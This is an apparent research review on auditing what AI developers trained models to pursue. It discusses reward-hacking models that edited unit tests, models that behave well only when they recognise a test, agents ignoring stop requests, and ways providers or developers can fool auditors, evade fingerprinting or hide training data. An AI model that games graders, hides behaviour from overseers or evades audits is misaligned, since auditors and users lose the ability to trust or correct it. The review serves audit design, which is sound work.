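A further check used two models that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained with RLVR on coding problems. Both had learned to get their reward by editing the unit tests. On the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the measurement had detected something broader than that specific behaviour.

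This is some of the best evidence so far that a measurement can detect a difference in what training rewarded, because each pair of models started from the same weights. But the comparison did not include a copy trained for as long on tests that it couldn't edit, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the increase.

The size of a gap is also hard to interpret without the original model for comparison. An auditor who treated any gap above 20 points as suspicious would flag the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and clear the Kimi model that had learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues warn against comparing the two families directly, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi is not an OpenAI model. A large gap shows only that a model follows its grader, not which behaviour the grader rewarded.

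### How long will it work, and who can use it?

The method relies on models accepting the invented facts. Højmark and colleagues used automated graders to search about 80,000 answers for remarks that the facts might be a test, then read the flagged answers and found one such remark. The graders could have missed others, and a model could have had doubts without writing them down. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may detect that their beliefs have been altered and suppress the behaviour the method is meant to measure.

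So far, developers have had little reason to train models to resist this kind of change. The researchers think today's models could probably learn to spot false facts with training.

A small gap is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero on a new model might mean only that training on the documents had not worked. Even a model that recalls an invented fact perfectly when asked directly may not use it in a complicated task.

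Outsiders can run the measurement on open models, and Apollo Research has published the documents. For a closed model, they would need permission to fine-tune it on text of their choice, which companies rarely give. To follow reward-seeking through training, they would also need the intermediate checkpoints. Fine-tuning the full set of 36 copies takes more than 700 million tokens per checkpoint, although testing one style with one pair of authorities requires only two copies.

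### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) examines grader awareness, meaning signs in a model's activations that it expects something to score its output. Grader awareness does not imply reward-seeking, because a model can expect to be scored without trying to raise its score.

In some training environments, especially coding tasks with graders that were easy to exploit, a tool that describes activations in words often detected that the model was aware of a grader without saying so. Linear probes supported this finding, but an attempt to measure the same thing with sparse autoencoders failed. In most cases the model seemed only to expect a grade, though in some it seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader.

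Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. Three behaviours that graders probably encourage became less common and the model earned less reward, so the representation affected its behaviour. But the effects were mostly superficial. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation, not all of them obviously desirable, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

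This looks much milder than the broken promises, but Anthropic made its model less aware of being graded, while Højmark and colleagues changed what their model believed a grader would reward. A model that learned to be honest for the sake of reward might stay honest out of habit when nothing reminds it of a grader, yet change its behaviour when it learns that graders now reward something else. The models also came from different companies, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the Højmark study, describes Anthropic's findings as consistent with the trend in o3 but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

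The finding about style is relevant to outsiders, who can see a model's presentation habits but not its activations. However, they can't assume that such a habit comes from awareness of a grader. When Anthropic made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the coding habits changed significantly while grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also have other causes.

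### What can an outsider measure?

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can measure whether a provider's update has changed the model's behaviour, though they can't change its beliefs through training or suppress its representations. Kaplan, whose experiments showed that reasoning can hide the effects of harmful fine-tuning, designed a tool to measure such changes. It sends the same questions to two versions of a model, and another model labels each answer as aligned or not aligned. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified.

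The instrument's main advantage is a known margin of error. Kaplan had every version answer all the questions twice, which should give a difference of zero apart from chance. For 40 versions and a set of questions on self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two cases, as one would expect from chance alone. From this kind of variation, he calculates the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time:

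smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The table gives this figure, in percentage points, for three comparisons in which the instrument found little or no change.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting being stopped or modified | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

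The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a change of 2 points in Qwen's acceptance of being stopped, with reasoning on, an auditor would need about 240 questions instead of 30. A better judge model would help much less, because most of the noise comes from randomness in the tested models. Readings of a single unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and an outside auditor of a commercial product can't control the servers.

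An auditor needs two versions to compare, but can save the old version's answers before the provider withdraws it. If the new version less often accepts being stopped, the cause could be a new reward, new training data or a new hidden instruction, and the instrument doesn't distinguish between these causes. Because Kaplan's questions look like tests, a model could also become more reward-seeking between versions and still give the answers it predicts a grader will reward, and the instrument would then read zero.

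## What if the provider recognises the auditor's queries?

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They checked Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. According to internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters (2025), staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

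Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year. But the documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, which were meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

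Meta's defence and the criticism can both be right. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches turn up 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scams but all of the ones the regulators find. Reuters doesn't report that Meta identified individual regulators' searches, and Meta didn't need to, because cleaning up the results of popular searches was enough.

A company that sells access to a language model could use software to recognise auditors' queries and answer them differently, without changing anything for its users. The model itself wouldn't have to recognise a test, work out its purpose or change its answers consistently, so an auditor who searched its reasoning for remarks about being tested would find nothing unusual. Most of the relevant research on language models concerns a simpler kind of cheating by companies that host or resell them.

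### Detecting a swapped model

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the detection of such swaps as a statistical test. An honest provider satisfies

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

for every prompt x that users might send, where P_spec is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y and P_actual is the probability that the service gives it. An auditor can check only some prompts. If the provider recognises those and sends them to the genuine model, the equation holds wherever the auditor looks and can fail everywhere else. Cai and colleagues conclude that this trivially defeats any test that relies on known prompts, such as a public benchmark.

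Some swaps are hard to detect even when the provider doesn't recognise the auditor. A provider can save money by storing the model's weights with less numerical precision (quantisation). Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. A statistical comparison of answers did better on a larger model, but was no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version.

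Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, get much better results by asking about moderately obscure facts. Almost every model knows the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. A model answers some questions between these extremes the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer them differently. In one comparison of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while the other models matched those answers only 44–79% of the time.

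The auditor first collects these questions from the developer's official service, then asks them again to measure how often the genuine model contradicts itself. From this the auditor calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on the rate of contradiction. If a reseller's answers differ from the stored ones on k of n questions, the auditor flags the reseller when

Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

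which means that the genuine model would rarely produce so many differences.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models. The method detected all 155 economically relevant swaps, those where the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model against itself. That result alone is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 17%, but another 28 tests in September 2026 also raised none, which lowers the limit to about 7%. The researchers also tested 28 real services on six platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. A flag shows that a service's answers are inconsistent with the official ones, but it doesn't establish the cause.

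Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, aim to catch providers that swap the model for only a fraction of requests. Their method needs only one text answer per prompt from the service, but the auditor must also have the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs that model over each answer and calculates

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

where s_t is how surprising the model finds token t (the negative of its log-probability), H_t is how surprising it would expect a token to be at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. A high z means that the advertised model would seldom write such an answer.

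Honest providers also use different settings, which can make all their answers look a little odd. The method therefore fits one sampling temperature to the whole batch so that the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if this count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Each of the 26 ordinary honest services triggered a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When about 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two of the other three settings involved the same substitute, the previous release of the advertised model on its developer's own platform. The method detected it 42% of the time on short answers, but at most 7% of the time on long ones, even when the substitute answered a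 quarter of the requests. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the method also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, so it can mistake a hidden instruction for a different model.

Neither set of experiments included a provider that recognised the auditor. Mei and colleagues assigned requests to the substitute at random, regardless of the prompt. Fang and colleagues made their questions harder to recognise by designing them to look ordinary and be easy to replace, but they acknowledge that the method offers no security against a provider that recognises the questions perfectly. Such a provider could pass the audit by sending the auditor's questions to the genuine model.

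### When the developer is the suspect

Both methods compare the audited service with something the auditor trusts, either the developer's official service or the model's weights. This works when the auditor suspects a reseller. If the auditor suspects the developer, the auditor can't trust the official service, and the weights are usually secret.

An auditor could still ask Fang and colleagues' questions through ordinary customer accounts, then through the account that the developer knows belongs to an auditor. A large difference in the answers would show that the accounts were getting different treatment, even if the auditor couldn't trust the answers from either. The difference might have an innocent explanation, because developers sometimes give evaluators a version with fewer safety filters. The comparison would also fail if the provider recognised the questions themselves, whichever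 account they came from.

Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. If auditors and customers could both check the certificate, they would know whether they were using the same model. The certificate would also have to cover the software around the model, since a filter in that software could single out an auditor's prompts. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way, it processed about 3% less text per second under heavy use. The developer would have to agree to install the system, and everyone would have to trust the hardware manufacturer. The certificate also wouldn't show how the developer trained the model.

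### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how much cheating it takes to pass an audit. They consider a regulator who tests a yes-or-no classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans, for equal treatment of two groups. The measure is the gap

d = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are now the approval rates of the two groups. The provider passes if the gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than a tolerance ε.

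A provider that knows which applications are in the audit can change some of the answers. Changing one answer in a group of 200 people moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, and a change has the most effect in the smaller group. The number of changed answers m must therefore satisfy

m ≥ ⌈(|d| − ε) n_min⌉

where n_min is the size of the smaller group and the brackets mean rounding up.

For example, suppose an audit covers 400 people, 200 in each group, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The classifier approves 112 people in one group (56%) and 100 in the other (50%), so the gap is 6 points and the provider should fail. If the provider changes two of the 112 approvals to rejections, the first rate falls to 55% and it passes. If one group had only 40 people, changing one answer in that group would be enough to hide the same 1-point excess over the tolerance.

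To catch this, the auditor can include verification queries for which it already knows the provider's normal answer, perhaps because it sent them through the public service earlier. If k of the n queries are of this kind, the probability of catching at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a verification query from the others. With q = 1 and 20 verification queries, the auditor catches two changes in 400 about 9.5% of the time and 20 changes about 64% of the time. If the provider recognises half of the verification queries and leaves those answers alone, q is 0.5 and the second figure falls to about 40%. If it recognises all of them, the auditor never catches anything.

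### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries, for example 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
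3. The auditor picks 400 at random and reads those answers through private information retrieval.

Private information retrieval lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies the list by its table of answers without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result. Each lookup took about 28 milliseconds with a 128-mebibyte database. The auditor learns only the answers it looks up, so the provider reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries.

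The provider now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 applications. If each group has 1,000 people, lowering the gap by one percentage point takes ten changed answers instead of two. Those changes are no easier to catch, because ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400. Passing is harder mainly because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full set does. To be reasonably sure of passing, the provider has to reduce the gap well below the tolerance, which takes more changes.

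The table continues the example. The chances of passing are approximate and leave out the verification queries. The last column assumes 20 verification queries with q = 1.

| What the provider does | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of passing | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 queries and cuts the gap to 5 points | 2 | 0.5% | Certain | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know them and cuts the gap to 5 points across 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | About half | 9.5% |
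| Doesn't know them and removes the gap completely | 60 | 3% | About three in four | 46% |

An honest provider with no gap would also pass only about three in four audits of this size, because chance differences between two samples of 200 people are often larger than 5 points. A regulator would need a larger audit or a higher tolerance to avoid failing honest providers.

Godinot and colleagues give a general formula. If N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, then

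⌈(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) N_min⌉

changed answers allow the provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is the safety margin. With 200 people per group and a 95% chance of passing, it is about 21 points, so no number of changes could achieve it with a tolerance of 5 points. The margin only falls below 5 points with about 3,500 people per group.

Godinot and colleagues prove that this many changes would be enough. They don't prove that fewer would fail, so their proof doesn't establish the lower bound they claim on the effort of cheating. A provider can make far fewer changes, as in the table's second row, if it accepts a serious risk of failing the audit. Its risk of being caught cheating is then no higher than in an ordinary audit.

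They also applied their formulas to seven comparisons between groups in three datasets, assuming the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. The oblivious audit roughly doubled the chance of catching the provider. For a classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, hiding half of the gap between racial groups took 39 changes in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. With 20 verification queries, the oblivious audit raised the chance of detection from 37% to 60%. For a hate speech classifier with a tiny gap and one small group, the chance of detection was still only 2.8% with 50 verification queries.

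These are calculations, not trials against a provider that was trying to cheat. In all seven comparisons, the number of changes in the oblivious audit is also about the number needed to remove the gap completely. The doubling therefore depends on the provider being cautious enough to remove the whole gap rather than try to hide half of it.

### From loan decisions to free text

An oblivious audit would need several changes before it could help with training objectives. The bound on m requires a measure that one answer can move only by a known amount. Free text has no such measure by itself, but a judge model could label each answer. For example, an auditor testing an agent's willingness to stop could measure the share of stop requests that the agent ignores, and each of the n answers would move the result by 1/n. To lower this share from 20% to 2% in 400 trials, a provider would have to change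 72 answers, compared with the two that hid the loan gap.

Verification queries are less useful when answers vary by chance. A loan classifier gives the same application the same answer every time, so one mismatch exposes a change. An agent that ignores 20% of stop requests may ignore one through an ordinary account and obey it in the audit even if the provider isn't cheating. Reducing the randomness wouldn't fully solve this. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely token at every step, and across 100 prompts the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from their own copies. The auditor would have to compare rates instead. If the agent ignored 80 of 400 requests through ordinary accounts and 8 of 400 in the audit, the difference would be unmistakable. With a tenth as many requests, the counts might be 8 and 1, which would be much weaker evidence.

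The provider would also have to answer every candidate query in advance, which is difficult when an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. The ShutdownMod experiments inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions, which suggests a solution. An auditor could give the provider thousands of recorded sessions and ask only for the agent's next action in each.

A harder problem is that the provider can read all the candidate queries, even though it can't see which ones the auditor picks. If 400 sessions in a set of 20,000 contain a stop request, the provider can easily find them and make the agent stop every time, without knowing which ones the auditor will read. In the loan audit, altering every application from one group would create an obvious new gap, but an agent that always stops looks obedient. Hiding the auditor's choice therefore provides little protection here. Detection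 would depend on verification queries that contain stop requests, and twenty queries picked at random from the full set would probably include none.

Godinot and colleagues discuss a stronger version in which the provider runs its model on encrypted prompts without being able to read them. The provider then couldn't pick out the stop requests, but encrypted computation is still slow and often requires changes to the model, even without a check that the provider ran the right one.

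For now, the simplest defence may be to run the whole audit through ordinary accounts, with prompts that look like normal work. The provider can't give the auditor special answers if it can't tell the auditor from a customer. But an auditor who needs raw reasoning traces or log-probabilities may have to ask for special access, and can then use ordinary accounts to check only the parts of the answer that customers also see.

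Even an audit that nobody could manipulate would establish less here than it does for loans. A loan audit directly measures the gap in approval rates, which is what the regulator wants to know, but the share of stop requests a model ignores is only evidence about what the developer rewarded.

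## Do the methods still work once developers know what auditors look for?

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a provider can always pass a fairness audit if it recognises every query and knows which answers the auditor would find believable. This is the strongest negative result on the question, but it assumes that the provider knows everything and can give any answer without sacrificing anything. How much a real developer can hide depends on how precisely it knows the tests and what it would have to give up to pass them.

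### A provider who knows what the auditor expects

Suppose a bank uses one model, h_p, to decide on its customers' loans and another, h_m, to answer an auditor's queries. The auditor wants to know whether h_m is fair, meaning it approves two groups at the same rate, and whether it could plausibly be the bank's real model. A model that approved everybody would be fair by this definition, but no auditor would believe that a bank used it.

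To judge plausibility, the auditor needs a prior, which is the set of models she could reasonably expect to see given what she knows about lending. Call this set H_a, and call the set of fair models F. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that

h_p ∈ H_a and H_a ∩ F ≠ ∅

The first condition means that the bank's real model is plausible, so the auditor never accuses an honest bank of lying. The second means that at least one plausible model is fair. Otherwise, the auditor could fail the bank without sending any queries.

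The bank knows F because it knows the fairness rule. If it also knows H_a, it can work out which models belong to both sets. The second condition guarantees that there is at least one, so the bank can answer the audit with that model and look both fair and honest. These answers don't depend on the real model, so the real model can be as unfair as the bank likes.

This setup favours the bank, which receives all the queries in one batch, recognises them as an audit and can give any answers it wants. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe this as a worst case for the auditor, who would often send queries one at a time. They also point out that regulators currently have to announce their audits in advance.

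Choosing queries carefully may not help either. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that changes its model after the audit but keeps the answers it has already given. If the platform's type of model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random, because the auditor can't use the answer to one query to predict the answer to another.

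### What a private dataset can and can't catch

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor collect a private set of cases with known correct answers, D_a. For loans, these could be past applicants whose repayment record the auditor knows. The auditor then accepts a model as plausible if its error on those cases is below a threshold τ:

H_a = {h : L(h, D_a) < τ}

The bank may know this rule, but it doesn't know the auditor's answers, so every decision it changes risks adding an error that the auditor can count. Its best strategy is therefore to start from its real model's decisions and change as few as possible to close the gap between the groups.

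In an invented example, the auditor has 400 past applicants, 200 from each group. The bank's real model gets 60 of them wrong, and the auditor tolerates 80 errors because lending is hard to predict. The bank can therefore add 20 errors and stay within the limit. If it makes them all in one group, it shifts that group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. On an easier task, where the real model makes 8 errors and the auditor tolerates 12, the same trick hides a difference of only 2 points.

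Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained classifiers to predict employment from US census data and to recognise features such as smiles in photographs of celebrities. The audited platform could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between groups. They then increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000 and measured how much the platform could still hide without exceeding the auditor's threshold. The amount fell to zero in only one of four cases, smile recognition, an easy task on which good models perform about equally well. The threshold was also strict. They set it at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, so an honest platform with a slightly worse model could have failed.

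The private dataset doesn't help if its correct answers show no gap between the groups. In that case, making the bank's decisions fair tends to bring them closer to the auditor's answers, so the manipulated model looks just as plausible as the real one. Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, which reduces the need for a private prior by hiding which of the model's answers the auditor will read.

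### How far the theorem applies to training objectives

An auditor of a language model can ask the same two questions about its answers: do they show a signature of the suspected objective, and do they look like the product's real answers? A developer who knows what the auditor would accept as normal could answer the audit with a different model that lacks the signature. Such a model should be easy to find. For example, if the signature is that an agent ignores requests to stop, the developer could use an earlier version that always stopped.

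The comparison is loose, however, because fairness is a property of the decisions themselves. A bank that gave all its customers the decisions it showed the auditor would be fair, but a developer that removed every signature of a training objective from a model, for every user, would still have trained the model on that objective.

In the theorem, the platform can also choose each answer freely. A provider that switches models for the audit comes close to this, but a model that hides its own behaviour can only do what it was trained to do in the situations it recognises.

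The private dataset is the hardest part to apply to language models. An auditor can find out who repaid a loan, but there is no record of how often an agent with a given objective should ignore a stop request. The closest substitute would be a private set of stop requests that the auditor has already tried on models trained for known objectives. Answers collected earlier through ordinary customer accounts would also help.

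A provider can still game an audit even if it can't switch models afterwards. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that use cryptography to prove that customers get the same model that passed the audit. If the provider knows the audit data in advance, it can choose its training data so that the model does well on those cases and badly on others. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data and the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

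Luck and colleagues recommend testing on data independent of both the model and its training data. The trick stops working if the provider has to commit to a model before the auditor draws new cases. Twenty new cases would have been plenty to tell 99% from 30%. An equivalent agent would stop in every published shutdown scenario but carry on in others.

### Knowing the method without knowing the probes

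Developers will often know roughly how auditors work without knowing their exact prompts. Two groups have tested how much this partial knowledge helps developers, one for model identity and the other for training data. Nobody seems to have tested it for training objectives.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method for detecting whether one model was derived from another. LLMPrint starts with 300 pairs of related words, such as "lion" and "tiger". For each pair, it searches for a prompt that makes the original model slightly more likely to answer with the first word than the second. Models derived from the original keep most of these preferences, while unrelated models don't. From their text output alone, LLMPrint detected 94.4% of the models that other people had made by further training Llama 3 8B, and it wrongly flagged none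 of the 373 models with other origins.

Hu and colleagues then retrained models that LLMPrint had detected, this time to avoid detection. The table shows the results for three levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Models still detected |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, word pairs and settings | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the instruction that opens every prompt, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
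| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

Keeping the word pairs secret gave little protection, since about 83% of the models escaped anyway. Hu and colleagues regard the results as evidence of strong robustness. That is hard to reconcile with the middle row, though they note that this attacker knew more than a real one probably would. The attacker in the last row also made up word pairs and optimised prompts for them, but used a differently worded instruction and different settings. The instruction and settings therefore seem to have mattered more than the secret words. The test covered only one original model, and Hu and colleagues don't report whether the retraining damaged the models' abilities.

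When LLMPrint missed a model that someone had retrained for ordinary reasons, the model had usually become worse at general benchmarks. For descendants of Mistral 7B, the largest drop on any of three benchmarks averaged about 20 percentage points, but for descendants of a small DeepSeek model it averaged 5 or 6. This doesn't show that deliberate evasion would also damage a model, because an attacker who knows the test can train the model only to defeat it.

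In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), Zhou, Yang and colleagues describe a way to test whether a developer trained a suspect model on a particular dataset. The auditor fine-tunes copies of five open models on the dataset, then finds examples on which fine-tuning clearly changed the answers of all five. If the suspect model's answers to most of those examples are closer to the fine-tuned copies' answers than to the originals', the auditor concludes that the suspect model was trained on the dataset.

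Detecting whether a model trained on a whole dataset is much easier than detecting whether it trained on a single problem, where detectors did no better than guessing on the WildTrace benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that hadn't, and all 160 results were correct. In a harder test, the models that hadn't used the data in question had trained on the other half of the same dataset, and the method wrongly flagged 5 of 100.

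Zhou and colleagues then tried to evade their own method. Having another model rephrase every answer didn't work, and neither did changing the sampling temperature. Removing the most revealing examples before training also failed, because the developer had to use its own comparison models to guess which examples those were, and few of its guesses matched the auditor's choices. The researchers assumed that the auditor would keep its comparison models secret, and they didn't test a developer who had obtained them.

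Training on less of the data worked better. With a random 75% of the examples, 2 of 40 models escaped detection. With 50%, some escaped on every dataset, including 3 of 10 on each of two datasets.

### What hiding costs

The failed attempts would have let the developer keep most of the benefit of the data, while the one that partly worked meant giving up half of it. This suggests that, in general, developers can remove a trace without losing much only if they don't need whatever produces it.

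Developers lose little by removing habits of style, because these habits don't benefit them. OpenAI had no reason to keep the goblins, and the best method of restoring variety to a model's outputs reduced quality by only about 2%. Auditors can expect known signatures of this kind to fade, whether or not anyone is trying to hide them.

A developer gives up more by removing behaviour that the training objective rewards. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing jobs because customers pay for finished jobs, and the agent finishes more of them by carrying on after some requests to stop. If the developer made the agent stop whenever anyone asked, it would finish fewer jobs. The auditor would lose its evidence of the old reward, but the change would also remove the danger that made the reward worth investigating.

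One objection is that the developer may not want the behaviour either. Customers presumably dislike an agent that ignores them, so an unwillingness to stop may be an accident of training that the developer would happily remove. In that case the developer could easily remove both the evidence and the problem. A narrow fix would be more worrying. The developer might train the agent on the published shutdown scenarios until it passes, look no further, and even believe that it had solved the problem. New scenarios would expose the narrow fix, as new data exposed the models that Luck and colleagues built.

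Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that behaviour is harder to hide than admissions. All their AuditBench models were trained not to confess, but some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, still appeared in ordinary replies. The automated investigator reliably found these by chatting. It identified the behaviour labelled "animal welfare" in 60 of 64 investigations with no special tools. It found a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64, so a short conversation can miss a behaviour even when nobody has removed it. The training against confessions was also designed to preserve the planted behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to suppress a behaviour only in front of an investigator.

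### Behaviour that differs for the auditor

Selective behaviour, in which a model changes its answers only for the auditor, avoids most of this drawback. In the fairness experiments, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues manipulated audits with four techniques, all of them standard ways of making a classifier fairer. A company that applied one of these to its decisions about customers would improve its model, so the cheating consists of applying it only to the auditor's queries.

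A developer who finds an unwelcome behaviour can leave it in place, remove it for everyone or hide it only from auditors. Let g be what the developer earns from the behaviour, q the probability that an audit finds it and L the loss if that happens. For selective hiding, let s be the cost of distinguishing auditors from other users, r the probability that the deception is discovered and M the loss if it is. M is likely to be larger than L, because the developer has also deceived a regulator.

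The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars: g = 10, L = 50, M = 100 and s = 1. q is 50%, and r is 5% in the first column of figures and 20% in the second.

| Choice | Expected cost | Auditor easy to recognise | Auditor hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the behaviour | qL | 25 | 25 |
| Remove it for everyone | g | 10 | 10 |
| Hide it from auditors | s + rM | 6 | 21 |

A developer does best to hide a trace of training if the auditor is easy to recognise, and to actually remove it if the auditor uses ordinary accounts and prompts that look like normal work. For a habit of style, g is close to zero, so the developer would remove it in either case.

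This calculation applies only if somebody decides to hide a behaviour. A model that learned during training to behave well whenever it recognises a test can hide one without its developer knowing, and penalties wouldn't deter that. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest how this could happen. A late training checkpoint broke its promises far less often after learning that its grader rewarded honesty. If a model can infer from a prompt that an honest answer will score well, it may give one in the audit and still behave differently in ordinary use.

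The argument from cost is therefore good evidence that developers won't hide a profitable behaviour by removing it completely. Auditors still have to rely on making their tests hard to recognise to catch selective hiding.

### Publish the methods or keep them secret?

The strongest reason to publish auditing methods is that many of them turn out not to work. Self-Critique, for example, looked like a useful detector of training problems until other researchers tested it. If an auditing firm had kept the method secret, it could have continued to accuse developers based on a test that was no better than chance.

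Publication also lets people compare methods on equal terms. Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 AuditBench models with their training data and the automated investigator, and they made a second set of models from the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Anyone with a new auditing tool can try it on the same planted behaviours. Developers can also run published tests before releasing a model. OpenAI didn't know that it was rewarding goblins, and a company in that position would want to find out. A developer accused of training for something harmful also needs to see how the auditor reached its conclusion to challenge it.

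Auditors have reason to keep their tests secret. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a known public dataset, or if it reuses a dataset after the provider has learned much of it. Every query reveals a test to the provider, so even a secret collection becomes less secure with use. A published test can also end up in later models' training data by accident, as probably happened with the Jones Foods scenario and Claude Opus 4.6.

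An auditor could get most of the benefits of publication, and avoid most of the danger, by releasing its method and error rates but keeping its current probes private. It could publish how it writes its stop requests, how often the test is wrong on models with known training, and every probe it no longer uses. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar for their comparison models, which the auditor could release after reaching a verdict if someone needs to reproduce the verdict.

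Secret probes are hard to trust, because the auditor could pick whichever ones produced the result it wanted. Cryptographic commitments can help. In the schemes Luck and colleagues studied, the provider publishes a code that fixes its model without revealing it. An auditor could publish a similar code for its probes before the audit and reveal the probes later, so anyone could check that it hadn't replaced any.

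Writing a probe after a model's release gives some of the protection that keeping the probe secret would. A developer can't change open weights that people have already downloaded, so a probe written after the release can't have influenced the model's training. The provider of a closed model can update it at any time, so the auditor would first need the provider to commit to a particular version.

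New probes are only useful if they differ from the old ones in ways the developer couldn't easily have prepared for. The LLMPrint attackers in the middle row had never seen the secret word pairs, but practising on their own pairs was usually enough. A developer could likewise practise on stop requests of its own. Rewording a published scenario would then add little, so the auditor would have to vary the kind of work, who asks the agent to stop and what the agent loses by stopping. A developer who trained an agent to stop across all these variations might well have fixed the problem.
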